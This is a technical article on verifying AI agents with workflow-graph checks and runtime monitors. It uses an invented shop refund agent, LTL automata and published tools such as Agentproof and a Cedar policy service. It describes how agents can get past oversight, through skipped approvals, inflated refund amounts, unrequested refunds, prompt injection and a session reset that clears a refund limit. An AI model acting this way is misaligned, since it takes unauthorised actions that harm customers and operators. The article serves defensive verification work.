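# Verifying AI agents before and during operation: workflow verification combined with runtime checks of behaviour

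## Agents, workflows and the times at which they can be checked

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, a program trained to produce text, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Agents answer customers, edit code, move files and pay out money. Verifying an agent means establishing whether it follows stated rules. Developers can try to do this before they release the agent, while it is running, or afterwards from its records. Some checks examine the workflow, meaning the steps that developers permitted in advance. Others compare what a running agent does with written rules or the user's request.

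Work on verifying AI agents has grown as companies have given agents more power to act. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of "action" tools, which edit files, run code or execute financial transactions directly, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Mistakes made with these tools can be harder to contain than a wrong answer in a chat window, which the user can ignore, because a wrong payment moves money as soon as it is executed.

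### Agents and tool calls

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The model plans a step, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. In Anthropic's example, an agent processing expense receipts reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may take a step that no developer scripted and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again.

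The model produces only text, so it cannot submit an expense claim by itself. Developers therefore give it a description of each available tool, including the tool's name and the arguments it takes. According to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, when one of the company's models invokes a tool, its response includes a structured block. In simplified form, the block might read `refund(order=1182, amount=40)`. This request to run an outside function with those arguments is a tool call. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the function and returns the result to the model. Runtime checking depends on this handover, because another program can inspect the call and refuse it before the function runs.

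### Workflows drawn as graphs

Developers often prefer not to let the model decide the whole course of a task. *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow predefined code paths, from agents, in which the model directs the process as it goes. Writers on verification tend to call both "agents", since a language model chooses actions in either case.

A workflow graph represents the permitted steps as a finite set of nodes *V* and the permitted transitions as a set of edges *E* ⊆ *V* × *V*, with one entry node and one or more exits. A path is a sequence of nodes *v*₀, *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ in which each consecutive pair (*v*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ₊₁) is an edge in *E*. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for a tool that extracts these graphs from four popular frameworks and checks them.

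Those frameworks differ considerably in how visible the graph is. It is most explicit in LangGraph. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, explains in its *Graph API* documentation that a developer adds nodes, which are functions that do some work, and joins them with edges. A normal edge always leads to the same next node, while a conditional edge calls a routing function that reads the application's current state and returns the name of the next node. In CrewAI the developer lists tasks and chooses whether they run in sequence or under a manager, so the graph is only implicit. Microsoft's AutoGen arranges agents in a group conversation, where an edge means that one participant may speak after another. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) nests agents inside sequential, parallel and looping containers, and Xavier and colleagues flatten that nesting into a graph.

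The last two descriptions are already becoming outdated. Google's *Welcome to ADK 2.0* lists graph-based workflows as a separate feature, and Microsoft (2026) presents its Agent Framework, which also offers them, as the successor to AutoGen. Explicit graphs are becoming easier to find, which helps anyone who wants to check them.

The same releases also support agents that plan as they run. Google's tutorial *ADK 2 Orchestration* recommends a graph when the developer can draw the flow before the input arrives, and a dynamic workflow when the shape of the work depends on the input. Many systems fall between the two. In LangGraph, for example, Send launches as many copies of a node as the data require at run time, and Command lets a node choose its successor during the run.

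Checking a graph can also reveal very little even when the graph is fixed. For example, a graph may have one node for the model and one for its tools, with an edge in each direction. Every possible order of tool calls is a path through that graph, so an exhaustive search of it cannot show that approval comes before payment. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) judge that most deployed agents plan dynamically, whereas static methods need a finite graph specified beforehand. If they are right, static checks of the graph cover only a minority of deployed agents.

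### An invented refund agent

Refunds are a stock example in the frameworks' own guides, and they make a convenient case here. Consider an invented agent that handles messages for an online shop. Its workflow has eight nodes:

```
start           →  classify
classify        →  router
router          →  look up order, or reply
look up order   →  human approval, or reply
human approval  →  refund, or reply
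refund          →  reply
reply           →  exit
```

At "classify", the model labels the customer's message. The router sends general questions to "reply" and anything about an order to "look up order". Once it has the order, the model either answers the customer or proposes a refund of a specific amount, which an employee approves or refuses. If the employee approves, the model makes the refund call and writes the amount into it.

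A norm is a statement of what an agent must, may or must not do. The shop has three norms: no refund may come before approval, the refund must equal the approved amount, and the agent must do only what the customer asked.

When the agent runs, software records its steps. An event is one recorded step as a checker sees it, and a trace is the ordered sequence of events in one run. A correct run might leave this trace:

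```
classify(refund request)
look_up_order(1182)
approval(granted, 40)
refund(1182, 40)
reply(sent)
```

A path through the graph contains only node names, while a trace can also contain arguments, results and decisions if the system is set up to record them. In *Agentproof*, an event has optional fields for the tool's name, the type of action and a decision, plus a set of tags. It has no dedicated field for an amount, and a checker that receives only the tool's name cannot distinguish a refund of 40 dollars from one of 400. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests monitors on recorded attacks from existing security benchmarks and similarly concludes that the value of monitoring depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express.

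Traces matter because a good result doesn't show whether the agent followed a good procedure. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. The prompts were identical and both final answers were correct, but the traces differed. Similarly, a customer of the shop who receives 40 dollars sees the same reply whether or not an employee approved the payment.

### Before, during and after a run

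Before deployment, developers have the agent's workflow graph but no runs to check. Static verification examines every path through the graph without running the agent, so its result applies to every future run that follows the graph. However, some frameworks allow the graph to change during a run, and Xavier and colleagues point out that the earlier guarantee may then no longer hold unless someone verifies the new graph.

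During a run, a runtime monitor receives events as they occur and compares them with a specification, which is a norm in a form that a program can check. The monitor has access to the actual amounts and order numbers, but it cannot check actions that the agent has yet to choose or paths that no run has taken. After the run, the whole trace is available for audits and for checks that require a completed run, such as whether the customer ever got a reply. However, checks at this stage are too late to stop a payment that the agent has already made.

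In the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, checking happens before execution in 15, during it in 8 and afterwards in 6. The other 9 have no defined time for it. Their "before execution" category is broader than "before deployment" because it includes systems that inspect a single finished plan just before an agent carries it out. Such a check covers only that run, while a check on the workflow graph applies to every run.

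When a check runs is separate from what it does with its finding. Verification determines whether a graph or a trace satisfies a norm. Monitoring is verification during the run, and a pure monitor reports a violation without intervening. Enforcement responds to the violation by blocking the call, altering it, pausing for a human or stopping the run. Dantas and colleagues had to sort the papers they reviewed by this distinction themselves, because the papers use "runtime monitoring" for both reporting and intervening. The distinction matters because a monitor can correctly log a refund of 400 dollars against an approval of 40 without preventing the 360-dollar loss.

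*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) gives a small example in which a workflow and a monitor both restrict an agent's actions. A LangGraph agent responds to computer incidents, and its workflow offers the model only the actions that make sense in the current state. The monitor then permits or refuses the action the model chooses. Guarded actions include destructive repairs and reports to outsiders. Separate application code validates approvals, so the model cannot obtain permission by claiming to have it. The paper presents four runs as an illustration of the mechanism, not as evidence of how often a model would choose an unsafe action.

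### Three faults

Suppose a developer at the shop adds an edge from "router" to "refund" to speed up small claims. The graph now contains the path start, classify, router, refund, reply, exit, which skips approval. A program can find that path by following the edges, without running the agent or predicting what the model would do. A runtime monitor could also catch the fault, but only once a run takes the new edge, which may never happen in ordinary testing.

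Even without the extra edge, the model could write 400 dollars into the refund call after the employee approves 40. The run would visit the same nodes in the same order as a correct one, and the graph holds no amounts, so searching the graph can't reveal the error. A checker has to compare the amount in the refund call with the amount in the approval event, and both exist only in a run. Developers can sometimes prevent this fault by design. According to LangChain's documentation, a tool in LangGraph can read data from the application's state that the model did not generate. A refund function could take the approved amount from there, though the invented agent's does not.

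The remaining fault is an unrequested refund. A customer writes to ask where a parcel is. The agent looks up the order, finds that the parcel is late and proposes a refund of 40 dollars. An employee approves it, and the agent pays out exactly 40 dollars. The steps are in the right order and the amount is correct, but the customer did not ask for a refund and may well not have learned where the parcel was. The approval does not fix this, because the employee may have seen only the order and the amount, not the message. If the customer had asked for a refund, the same actions would have been correct, so a checker can find the fault only by comparing the actions with the request. This comparison is an alignment check, which tests whether an action serves what the user asked for and the operator authorised. It is also relevant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material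 that the agent reads to steer it towards something the user never wanted.

### Model checking and runtime verification

Both ways of checking an agent are much older than language models. Model checking dates from the early 1980s. An engineer describes a system as a finite set of states and transitions and writes the required property in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time. A program then explores every reachable state and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a path that breaks it. SPIN and NuSMV are well-known model checkers, and each requires a model written in its own input language. Xavier and colleagues give the length of the SPIN model for an email-sorting agent as about 60 lines. That agent has eight nodes, like the refund agent.

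Runtime verification checks a single execution rather than all possible paths. It monitors the execution's trace against a specification, often using a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads events one by one and can flag a violation. It needs observable events but no model of the system's internals, so it looks well suited to language models. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) argues that the opaque reasoning of these models makes formal verification before deployment impractical. This is a fair judgement of the model itself, but it does not apply to the workflow around the model, because a program can completely search a graph of a dozen nodes.

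Agents are still hard to model-check because the finite model leaves out the most consequential component, the language model. *Lean4Agent* (2026) handles this by explicitly assuming that a language-model step can deliver its postconditions if it starts with its preconditions met. If the refund step has the postcondition "the amount paid equals the amount approved", the workflow may well pass because the check assumes the step can meet that condition, even though the step breaks it when the language model writes 400. Size is another obstacle. Dantas and colleagues found verified systems that handle between 5 and 30 actions, but long software tasks may take hundreds.

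The first difficulty for runtime verification is obtaining records of what agents do. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients, logging every model call, reasoning step and tool invocation would be impractically expensive, and several companies hold the data and do not share them. There is also no common format for agent traces.

The rules are harder still. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a mapping of 262 papers, lists several assumptions of classical testing that agents break. One is that the same test gives the same result, but an agent may take different routes from the same starting point. Another is that engineers can state requirements explicitly, but goals such as "escalate appropriately" are partial and depend on context. The shop's first two norms avoid this difficulty because an engineer can write them down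 once for every customer. However, the norm "the agent does only what the customer asked" has no definite content until a customer writes in, and then its content depends on what that message means, in ordinary and perhaps ambiguous language.

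## Norms and how to state them so that a machine can check them

A norm written in English leaves out details needed to check it by machine. For example, "No refund before approval" does not specify whether one approval covers two refunds, or whether a run without any refund still needs an approval. Whoever writes the specification has to decide, and a bad decision is hard to notice because the checker still runs without errors but enforces a slightly different norm.

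### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

An obligation is something the agent must do, such as replying to every customer. A prohibition is something it must not do, such as paying a refund before an employee approves it. A prohibition can also be stated as an obligation to refrain from the action. A permission is something the agent may do, such as looking up an order. No trace can violate a permission, because the agent breaks no norm by leaving it unused.

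No set of rules mentions every action, so the designer has to choose whether the agent may do whatever no rule forbids, or only what some rule permits. AWS chose the second, stricter option for a service that checks an agent's tool calls before they reach the tools. The service became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Developers write its rules in Cedar, an open-source language in which each rule either permits or forbids. In an example from AWS, a rule permits the user "refund-agent" to call the refund tool when the amount is below 500 dollars. If that is the only rule, the service denies a refund of 600 dollars because no rule permits it. A rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it.

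Permit and forbid rules apply only when an agent makes a request. They cannot enforce an obligation by themselves, because an agent that fails to reply makes no request for the service to refuse.

### Safety and liveness

In 1985, Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave what became the standard definition of this difference between a wrong action and a missing one. They treated a property as the set of runs that satisfy it, where a run may go on forever. A run that breaks a safety property does so after a finite number of events, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. No finite trace can break a liveness property, because every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies the property. They also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

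"No refund before approval" is a safety property because once a trace contains a refund with no earlier approval, no later event can make the run acceptable. "Every customer eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property because the reply might still come after any number of steps. A monitor can therefore never report a violation of the reply rule while the run is unfinished.

The runs of a refund agent do end, and a reply still missing at that point is a failure. But the checker must then detect that the run has ended and have a rule for what to conclude. Developers can often avoid waiting for the end of the run by adding a deadline. "Reply within five steps" is a safety property because the checker can report a violation after five steps without a reply. Similarly, one of the policies that Xavier and colleagues wrote for *Agentproof* requires an agent to anonymise personal data within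 three steps of fetching them.

The word "safety" is used more loosely in writing on agents. Dantas and colleagues define a safety property as any temporal-logic formula that they can evaluate on a plan's finite trace, so even "eventually reply" counts as one.

### Linear temporal logic over finite traces

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual notation for norms about order. It starts from propositions that are true or false at each event. For the shop, let *refund* be true at a refund call, and let *approve* be true at an approval event whose decision is "granted". With ¬ for "not", three operators cover most of what the shop needs:

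- G *p*, "always *p*": *p* is true at this event and at every later one.
- F *p*, "eventually *p*": *p* is true at this event or at some later one.
- *p* U *q*, "*p* until *q*": *q* is true at this event or some later one, and *p* is true at every event before that.

More exactly, in a trace of *n* events, the formula *p* U *q* holds at position *i* if there is a position *j* with *i* ≤ *j* ≤ *n* such that *q* is true at *j* and *p* is true at every *k* with *i* ≤ *k* < *j*. The bound *n* makes this the finite-trace version of the logic, in which anything a formula requires to happen eventually must happen before the run ends. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first event.

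A ban on all refunds is G ¬*refund*, and the duty to reply is F *reply*. For "no refund before approval", the obvious attempt is ¬*refund* U *approve*: no refund until an approval. Now take a customer who asks where a parcel is and gets an answer:

```
classify(parcel question)
look_up_order(1182)
reply(sent)
```

The formula is false even though the agent paid nothing and needed no approval, because "until" requires *approve* to become true at some point. A checker that uses this formula would report a violation for every customer who only has a question.

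The weak until operator, written W, fixes this by dropping the requirement that *q* ever happens. The formula *p* W *q* means (*p* U *q*) or G *p*. On the parcel trace, G ¬*refund* is true, so ¬*refund* W *approve* is also true. The first attempt used the ordinary, "strong" until, and ¬*refund* U *approve* is equivalent to ¬*refund* W *approve* together with F *approve*. It therefore combined the prohibition the shop wanted with an obligation it did not want, that every run include an approval. This is an instance of Alpern and Schneider's theorem, with the weak until as the safety part and F *approve* as the liveness part.

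### From the norm to an automaton

A program can translate such formulas into finite automata. The one for ¬*refund* W *approve* has three states and starts in Waiting:

| Current state | Granted approval | Refund | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Violated | Waiting |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The correct run from the previous section takes it through these states:

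```
event                        state afterwards
classify(refund request)     Waiting
look_up_order(1182)          Waiting
approval(granted, 40)        Approved
refund(1182, 40)             Approved
reply(sent)                  Approved
```

If a developer has added the edge from "router" to "refund", the agent can produce a shorter run:

```
event                        state afterwards
classify(refund request)     Waiting
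refund(1182, 40)             Violated
reply(sent)                  Violated
```

The automaton detects the fault at the second event.

The parcel question leaves the automaton in Waiting when the run ends. Strong and weak until have the same transition table and differ only in whether a run that ends in Waiting passes. A monitor that raises an alarm only on entering Violated therefore implements weak until, even if its developer wrote strong until in the formula.

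Under this table, one approval covers two refunds, or any number, because nothing leads out of the state Approved. This may not be what the shop wants. To require a new approval for each refund, the developer changes one entry so that a refund in Approved leads back to Waiting. A second refund without a second approval then leads to Violated.

Amounts are harder to check because an automaton with a fixed set of states cannot store an arbitrary number. The usual solution is to do the arithmetic outside the automaton. The program that converts raw events into propositions compares the refund with the approved amount and sets a proposition *mismatch* when they differ. The norm is then G ¬*mismatch*, which an automaton can check with only two states.

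### A published rule that looks the wrong way

Mistakes about order also turn up in published specifications. Among the 15 policies that Xavier and colleagues wrote is one called `deploy_requires_approval`, for agents that release software. They trace it to the change-management controls in SOC 2, an auditing standard for companies that handle other people's data. The purpose of such a control is presumably that somebody approves a change before it goes live. Their rule is:

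```
tool:deploy -> F tool:approve
```

In ordinary LTL, this would mean that if a deployment happens, an approval happens at some later time. Xavier and colleagues use a narrower meaning, in which the approval must come before the next deployment. Their automaton has three states: idle, waiting and violated. A deployment moves it from idle to waiting, and an approval moves it back. A second deployment while it is waiting is a violation. Their proof describes no step for the end of a trace, so a run that ends in the waiting state is not a violation.

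Running short traces through those transitions, and through the automaton for "no deployment before approval", gives different verdicts in three cases out of five:

| Trace | Published deploy rule | No deployment before approval |
|---|---|---|
| approve, deploy | passes | passes |
| deploy, approve | passes | violated |
| deploy | passes | violated |
| deploy, deploy | violated | violated |
| approve, deploy, deploy | violated | passes |

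An agent satisfies the rule if it deploys once and never gets approval, or if it deploys first and asks for approval afterwards. A refused request for approval would also satisfy the rule, because `tool:approve` matches the tool's name and not its result.

The software may be stricter about the end of a trace than the published proof. Xavier and colleagues report that their static analysis, using a rule of the same form, flagged a workflow for a missing human review after an email draft. The published transitions allow that result only if the workflow can draft twice. But even if the software fails every run that ends in the waiting state, it would still accept an approval that comes after the deployment.

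A developer cannot write the intended norm directly in the same language, because the grammar has no operators for the past and its "until" takes only a plain event on the left, which rules out ¬*deploy*. However, if the recording software attaches a tag such as `not_deploy` to every event that is not a deployment, the developer can use `not_deploy U tool:approve` to check the norm during a run. The published automaton for "until" has no failure at the end of a trace, so it behaves as weak until, which is the behaviour this norm needs. This workaround does not work directly for the check before deployment, where the nodes of the graph yield only tool names and node types.

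Xavier and colleagues report that all 15 policies fit their language and that none needed past-time operators. They acknowledge a selection bias, because the same team wrote the policies and the language. There may also be another problem. A policy writer can fit a requirement about the past into a language without past-time operators by restating it as a requirement about the future, and for the deploy rule this changed the meaning.

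AWS's newer rules for whole sessions look backwards instead. *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if a matching approval occurred "formerly within 1h". The approval must be for the same stock and the same number of shares, and its output must record that the answer was yes. The service evaluates the rule when the agent asks to sell. Everything relevant has already happened by then, so the result does not depend on how the end of a trace is treated. Without the time limit, a rule that an approval must occur at some point before every refund is equivalent to ¬*refund* W *approve*. Matching the fields also covers the shop's second norm, because a refund of 400 dollars would fail the rule if there were no approval for 400.

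One approval would still match two identical sales within the hour, unless the developer also limits the number of sales with the language's `count` operator. The history covers a single session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. If the caller starts a new session, earlier approvals disappear and the service refuses the sale, which is safe. A limit on the number of refunds is not safe in this case, because the count restarts from zero and the caller can exceed the limit. AWS warns about this in its documentation.

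### "Refund only if reasonable"

The norms so far have concerned order and amounts. Suppose the shop adds a norm that allows refunds only when they are reasonable. Temporal logic can express this as G(*refund* → *reasonable*), which requires *reasonable* to be true at every refund, but it doesn't help decide when *reasonable* is true. Other forms of specification handle this with varying success.

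A trigger-and-condition rule names an event and a test that a program applies when the event occurs. AgentSpec, a rule language for agents, works this way. In the similar Cedar rule for refunds, the call is the trigger and "amount below 500" is the condition. A developer who wants refunds to be "reasonable" has to express that as a condition. A threshold is easy to check, but one of 500 dollars would allow a refund of 499 on an order worth 20 and refuse a full refund for a broken 600-dollar television. The developer could instead call a language model to classify the refund as reasonable or not, but the rule would then be formal only in appearance, because its result would depend on the model's output.

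Researchers on robots and other autonomous systems have developed a richer form, called SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Each rule has a default and a list of exceptions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the exceptions are ordered and the last one whose condition is true takes priority. Its example is a robot that supervises exercise for patients with diabetes. When the patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they are doing. If the exercise has caused physical problems, it suspends the session and calls a nurse. When a patient has stopped early, has already been encouraged and is in pain from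 the exercise, every condition is true, but only the last exception applies.

A rule for the shop in the same form might be:

```
IF the customer asks for a refund
    THEN propose a full refund WITHIN 1 day OTHERWISE alert the manager
UNLESS the order is more than 30 days old
    IN WHICH CASE offer store credit
UNLESS the item arrived broken
    IN WHICH CASE propose a full refund
```

A customer with a broken item from an old order gets a full refund, because the later exception takes precedence. These rules are closer to a sensible employee's reasoning than a threshold is, and they include an obligation with a deadline and a fallback. But they replace the word "reasonable" with the cases somebody thought of, so a customer who has returned 30 broken televisions this year still falls under the rule for broken items. Someone must also establish that the television is broken.

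As the number of rules grows, they can contradict one another. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) gives an example of two rules for a care robot that detects that its user has fallen. One requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes, except in the most severe emergencies. The other forbids that call for two minutes if the emergency level is below 2. After a fall at level 1, the robot must therefore both make and not make the call within two minutes. An existing tool translates such rules into a process algebra, a formal notation for behaviour over time, and a model checker searches for a situation in which no behaviour satisfies them all.

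Satisfiability checking, which Feng, Marsso and colleagues applied to such requirements in 2024, can also find conflicts between rules. It translates the rules into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a trace in which the trigger occurs and every formula is true. If none exists, the rules conflict. In the example of the fallen user, the call would have to come both within two minutes of the fall and more than two minutes after it, which is impossible.

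The model checker's counterexamples are hard to read for the lawyers and ethicists who write these rules, so Kleijwegt and colleagues had a language model explain them and suggest repairs. In a study, two groups each worked on sets of four rules with a 25-minute limit. With the model's help, both groups resolved all four, one of them in half the time allowed. Without it, both ran out of time after resolving two. The sample was very small, and "resolved" meant only that the rules no longer conflicted. The tool can propose deleting a rule, which also removes a conflict.

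Checking for conflicts does not help with vagueness either. "Refund only if reasonable" is consistent with the shop's other norms because the solver can set *reasonable* to either true or false.

The remaining option is to write the policy in plain language and let software formalise it. AWS offers this for Cedar. A language-based tool interprets the developer's sentence, proposes candidate policies, checks that they fit the descriptions of the available tools, and applies automated reasoning to them. The refund limit of 500 dollars in AWS's example translates well because the English sentence already names the user, the action and the amount. The same documentation warns that policies "must be clear and unambiguous". "Refund only if reasonable" does not meet this requirement, and it has no faithful translation if the refund tool takes only an order number and an amount. Translating it as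 "below 500 dollars" would produce a valid policy that fits the tool, and the developer would have to notice that the original sentence contained no such limit.

### How often translation goes wrong

Researchers have measured this kind of error on planning problems, which are simpler than norms. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes a problem by its objects, initial state and goal, and a program called a planner searches for actions that lead from that state to the goal. If a language model writes the wrong goal, the planner will solve for that goal instead of the intended one.

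*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) pairs 145,918 English descriptions with correct PDDL versions, from three toy settings, including block stacking. It tests whether a model's output is readable as PDDL, has a solution, and describes the same problem as the reference. The last test is difficult because the same goal can be written correctly in many ways. The program turns both problems into graphs, fills in the facts that each goal implies, and looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the graphs identical. Of the problems that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were readable and 94.4% solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. Additional training raised the share correct for Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to 34.2%, the best result in the study. Part of the shortfall arose because the models kept adding object types that the supplied setting did not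 have, and their scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored types.

These figures are now history. Dantas and colleagues still relied on them in 2026 when they called specification the bottleneck for safe agents, but newer models do far better on the same benchmark. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave three models about 60 problems per run and up to three attempts at each, with feedback in between. They also tested PDDL 2.1, an extension with numbers and durations:

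| Model | Planetarium: same meaning as the reference | Same, with one worked example | PDDL 2.1: exact match in structure | Same, with one worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 41.7% | 0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 25.0% | 21.7% |

The repeated attempts explain little of the improvement on Planetarium, since GPT-5.5 scored 93.2% and Opus 4.7 scored 96.7% on the first try without a worked example. Sixty problems is a small sample, but a jump from a quarter to nearly all is too large to be explained by sampling. The newer models may have seen the benchmark in training, since its data have been public since 2024.

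The low scores on PDDL 2.1 are harder to interpret. A correct translation can fail a test that requires an exact match in structure. On Planetarium, Opus 4.7 without a worked example matched the reference exactly in only 76.7% of cases, although all its answers had the right meaning. Rosa and colleagues had no test of meaning for PDDL 2.1, so the true error rate could be anywhere from small to very large. The PDDL 2.1 results matter most for the shop, whose norms involve amounts and deadlines.

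Checks that do not need a correct reference were of limited help. The process accepted problems that were readable, solvable and approved by a language model acting as critic, and at least 93% of the PDDL 2.1 problems from the two stronger models passed. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 outputs by hand and agreed with the critic on 13, barely more than expected by chance. The critic had accepted 12 of these outputs, 3 of which misrepresented the task, and rejected the other 12, 8 of which were faithful. The main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini as the critic, and a stronger model might judge better.

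All of these tests also start from English that is already precise. A typical Planetarium description lists which block is on which and whether the robot's arm is empty. High scores on these tests show that a model can translate clear statements into a formal language, but not that it can work out what a shop means by "reasonable", which has no reference translation to compare with until the shop decides what it means.

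When a norm is clear, developers can test its automaton with little effort and without a reference or a critic. They can write down a few short traces, mark which ones the norm should allow, and run them through the automaton. The deploy rule would have failed this test on a trace of two events, a deployment followed by an approval. With AWS's service, developers can also run a new rule in a log-only mode, which records what the rule would have decided about real requests without blocking any.

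## Checking the workflow graph before the agent runs

A program can run the automaton for "no refund before approval" along the paths of the workflow graph before the agent handles any messages. Commercial platforms do little checking of this kind. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) compared ten of them and found that four had no built-in check of a workflow before it runs. Six checked that inputs and outputs fit together, and only LangGraph and CrewAI checked how the agents are connected. *Agentproof* (Xavier and colleagues, March 2026) goes further for the four frameworks it supports.

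### Extracting a typed graph

*Agentproof* adds types to the workflow graph's nodes *V* and edges *E*. In slightly simplified notation, the typed graph is a tuple *G* = (*V*, *E*, *κ*ᵥ, *κ*ₑ, *T*, *v*₀, *X*), where *v*₀ is the entry and *X* is the set of exits. The function *κ*ᵥ gives each node one of eight kinds: entry, exit, tool, language model, router, human, subgraph or passthrough. The function *κ*ₑ labels each edge as direct, conditional, parallel or loop, and *T* lists the tools each tool node can call. In the refund agent, "look up order" and "refund" are tool nodes, "classify" is a language-model node and "human approval" is a human node.

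Each framework needs its own extractor. For LangGraph, the extractor reads nodes and edges from the compiled graph and infers each node's kind from its name and attached tools. For ADK, it walks down the tree of nested agents and adds an edge for each step in a sequence, each parallel branch and each return to the start of a loop. For AutoGen, it adds an entry and an exit, and connects a participant to the exit if nobody else may speak after them. For CrewAI, it creates one node per task and derives the edges from the order the developer chose and from which tasks need another task's output.

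Xavier and colleagues tested the extractors on 27 small cases that used stand-ins for real framework objects. The extractors found every node and edge but had trouble recognising human steps. In LangGraph, the program treats a node as human if its name contains "human". It therefore classifies a node called "manager sign-off" as a language-model node, which causes a false alarm about missing oversight. A more dangerous mistake is to count a model step as human, as would happen with a node called "humanize reply" in which a model makes the text sound friendlier. Xavier and colleagues plan to identify human steps from LangGraph's interrupt markers instead, which make a run pause before or after a node.

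### Six structural checks

*Agentproof* runs six checks that need only the graph and its types:

| Check | Condition | A change to the refund agent that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit reachability | A path leads from the entry to every exit | "reply" loses its edge to "exit" |
| Reverse reachability | Every node reachable from the entry has a path to an exit | "refund" leads only to a retry step, which leads only back to "refund" |
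| Dead ends | Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge | "refund" loses its edge to "reply" |
| Router shape | Every edge out of a router is conditional | "router" gets a direct edge to "reply" |
| Human presence | The graph contains at least one human node | The developer deletes "human approval" |
| Tool declaration | Every tool node names at least one tool | "refund" names no tool |

The algorithms are standard. For reverse reachability, the program follows edges forwards from the entry to collect the set Reach(*v*₀), then backwards from the exits to collect RevReach(*X*). The check passes if Reach(*v*₀) ⊆ RevReach(*X*). A run can get trapped at any node in the first set but not the second. When a check fails because of a trapped or stuck node, the program returns a path from the entry to that node, so the developer can see how a run would get there.

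The router-shape check catches a kind of mistake that developers make in real projects. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) lists a bug in one of NVIDIA's NeMo projects in which an unconditional edge and a router both fired, which left the end of the workflow unreachable. In another NeMo bug, a final node had no edge to the end, so the workflow never terminated. Developers have since fixed both.

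### A human node somewhere, or on every path

A graph can pass the human-presence check and still let the agent pay refunds without approval. When the developer adds the edge from "router" to "refund", the node "human approval" is still in the graph, so the check passes. It would pass even if no path led to that node. Suppose the developer redirects the edge that leaves "look up order" so that it goes to "refund" instead of "human approval", and nothing leads to the approval node any more. The exit is still reachable, no reachable node is stuck, and a human node exists. By their published definitions, all six checks pass, although no employee will see a refund before the agent pays it.

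The option `require_human=True` requires only that a human node exist, not that a human review everything. The example on the package's page makes this easy to overlook. Xavier and colleagues define a five-node pipeline in which a human reviews data before a tool stores them, and they verify it with this option. A developer could reasonably read the option as a guarantee of full review.

An optional check tests the stronger condition that every path from the entry to a node that can call a sensitive tool passes through a human node. The developer names the set *S* of sensitive tools. The program then deletes all human nodes and their edges and searches again from the entry. If it can still reach a node that can call a tool in *S*, at least one path to that node has no human node on it.

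For the shop, *S* contains only the refund tool. After deleting "human approval" from the original graph, the program can reach "classify", "router", "look up order", "reply" and "exit", but not "refund", so the graph passes. With the extra edge, it can reach "refund" and reports the path from "start" through "classify" and "router" to "refund". The check also finds the fault in the graph with the abandoned approval node.

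*PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a similar check on much larger graphs, which its software generates from written policies for an airline (158 nodes), a retailer (104) and a telecoms company (127). The check requires an authorising step for every action that changes data. Its only flag across the three graphs was for the telecoms agent's tool for switching roaming off, which no path authorised. A manual review found that the graph was right, because the policy lets the agent switch roaming on but not off. These results do not show how often the software generates a faulty graph, because an automated review had already used the findings of the same checks during generation.

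Researchers on business processes developed a stricter standard in the late 1990s. They model a workflow as a Petri net, in which tokens move from place to place as work proceeds, so several branches can be active at once. *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, by van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, defines a workflow as sound if a case (one run of the workflow) can always still finish, nothing is left running when it does, and every activity can occur in at least one case. The last condition rules out the abandoned approval node, because no case can reach it.

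The condition that nothing is left running matters when an agent runs branches in parallel. For example, one branch could close the case while another is still paying a refund. *Agentproof* labels parallel edges but defines a trace as a single sequence of nodes, so it cannot represent two branches active at once. This limitation can also cause false alarms. Suppose "look up order" starts a fraud check and a human approval at the same time, and "refund" waits for both. A human approves every refund, but the test for paths without a human step still flags the path through the fraud check.

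More expressive models are harder to check. Soundness is decidable for ordinary workflow nets, meaning that a program can always determine whether a net is sound. Van der Aalst and colleagues explain that soundness becomes undecidable once a workflow can cancel work in progress.

### Searching the graph and the automaton together

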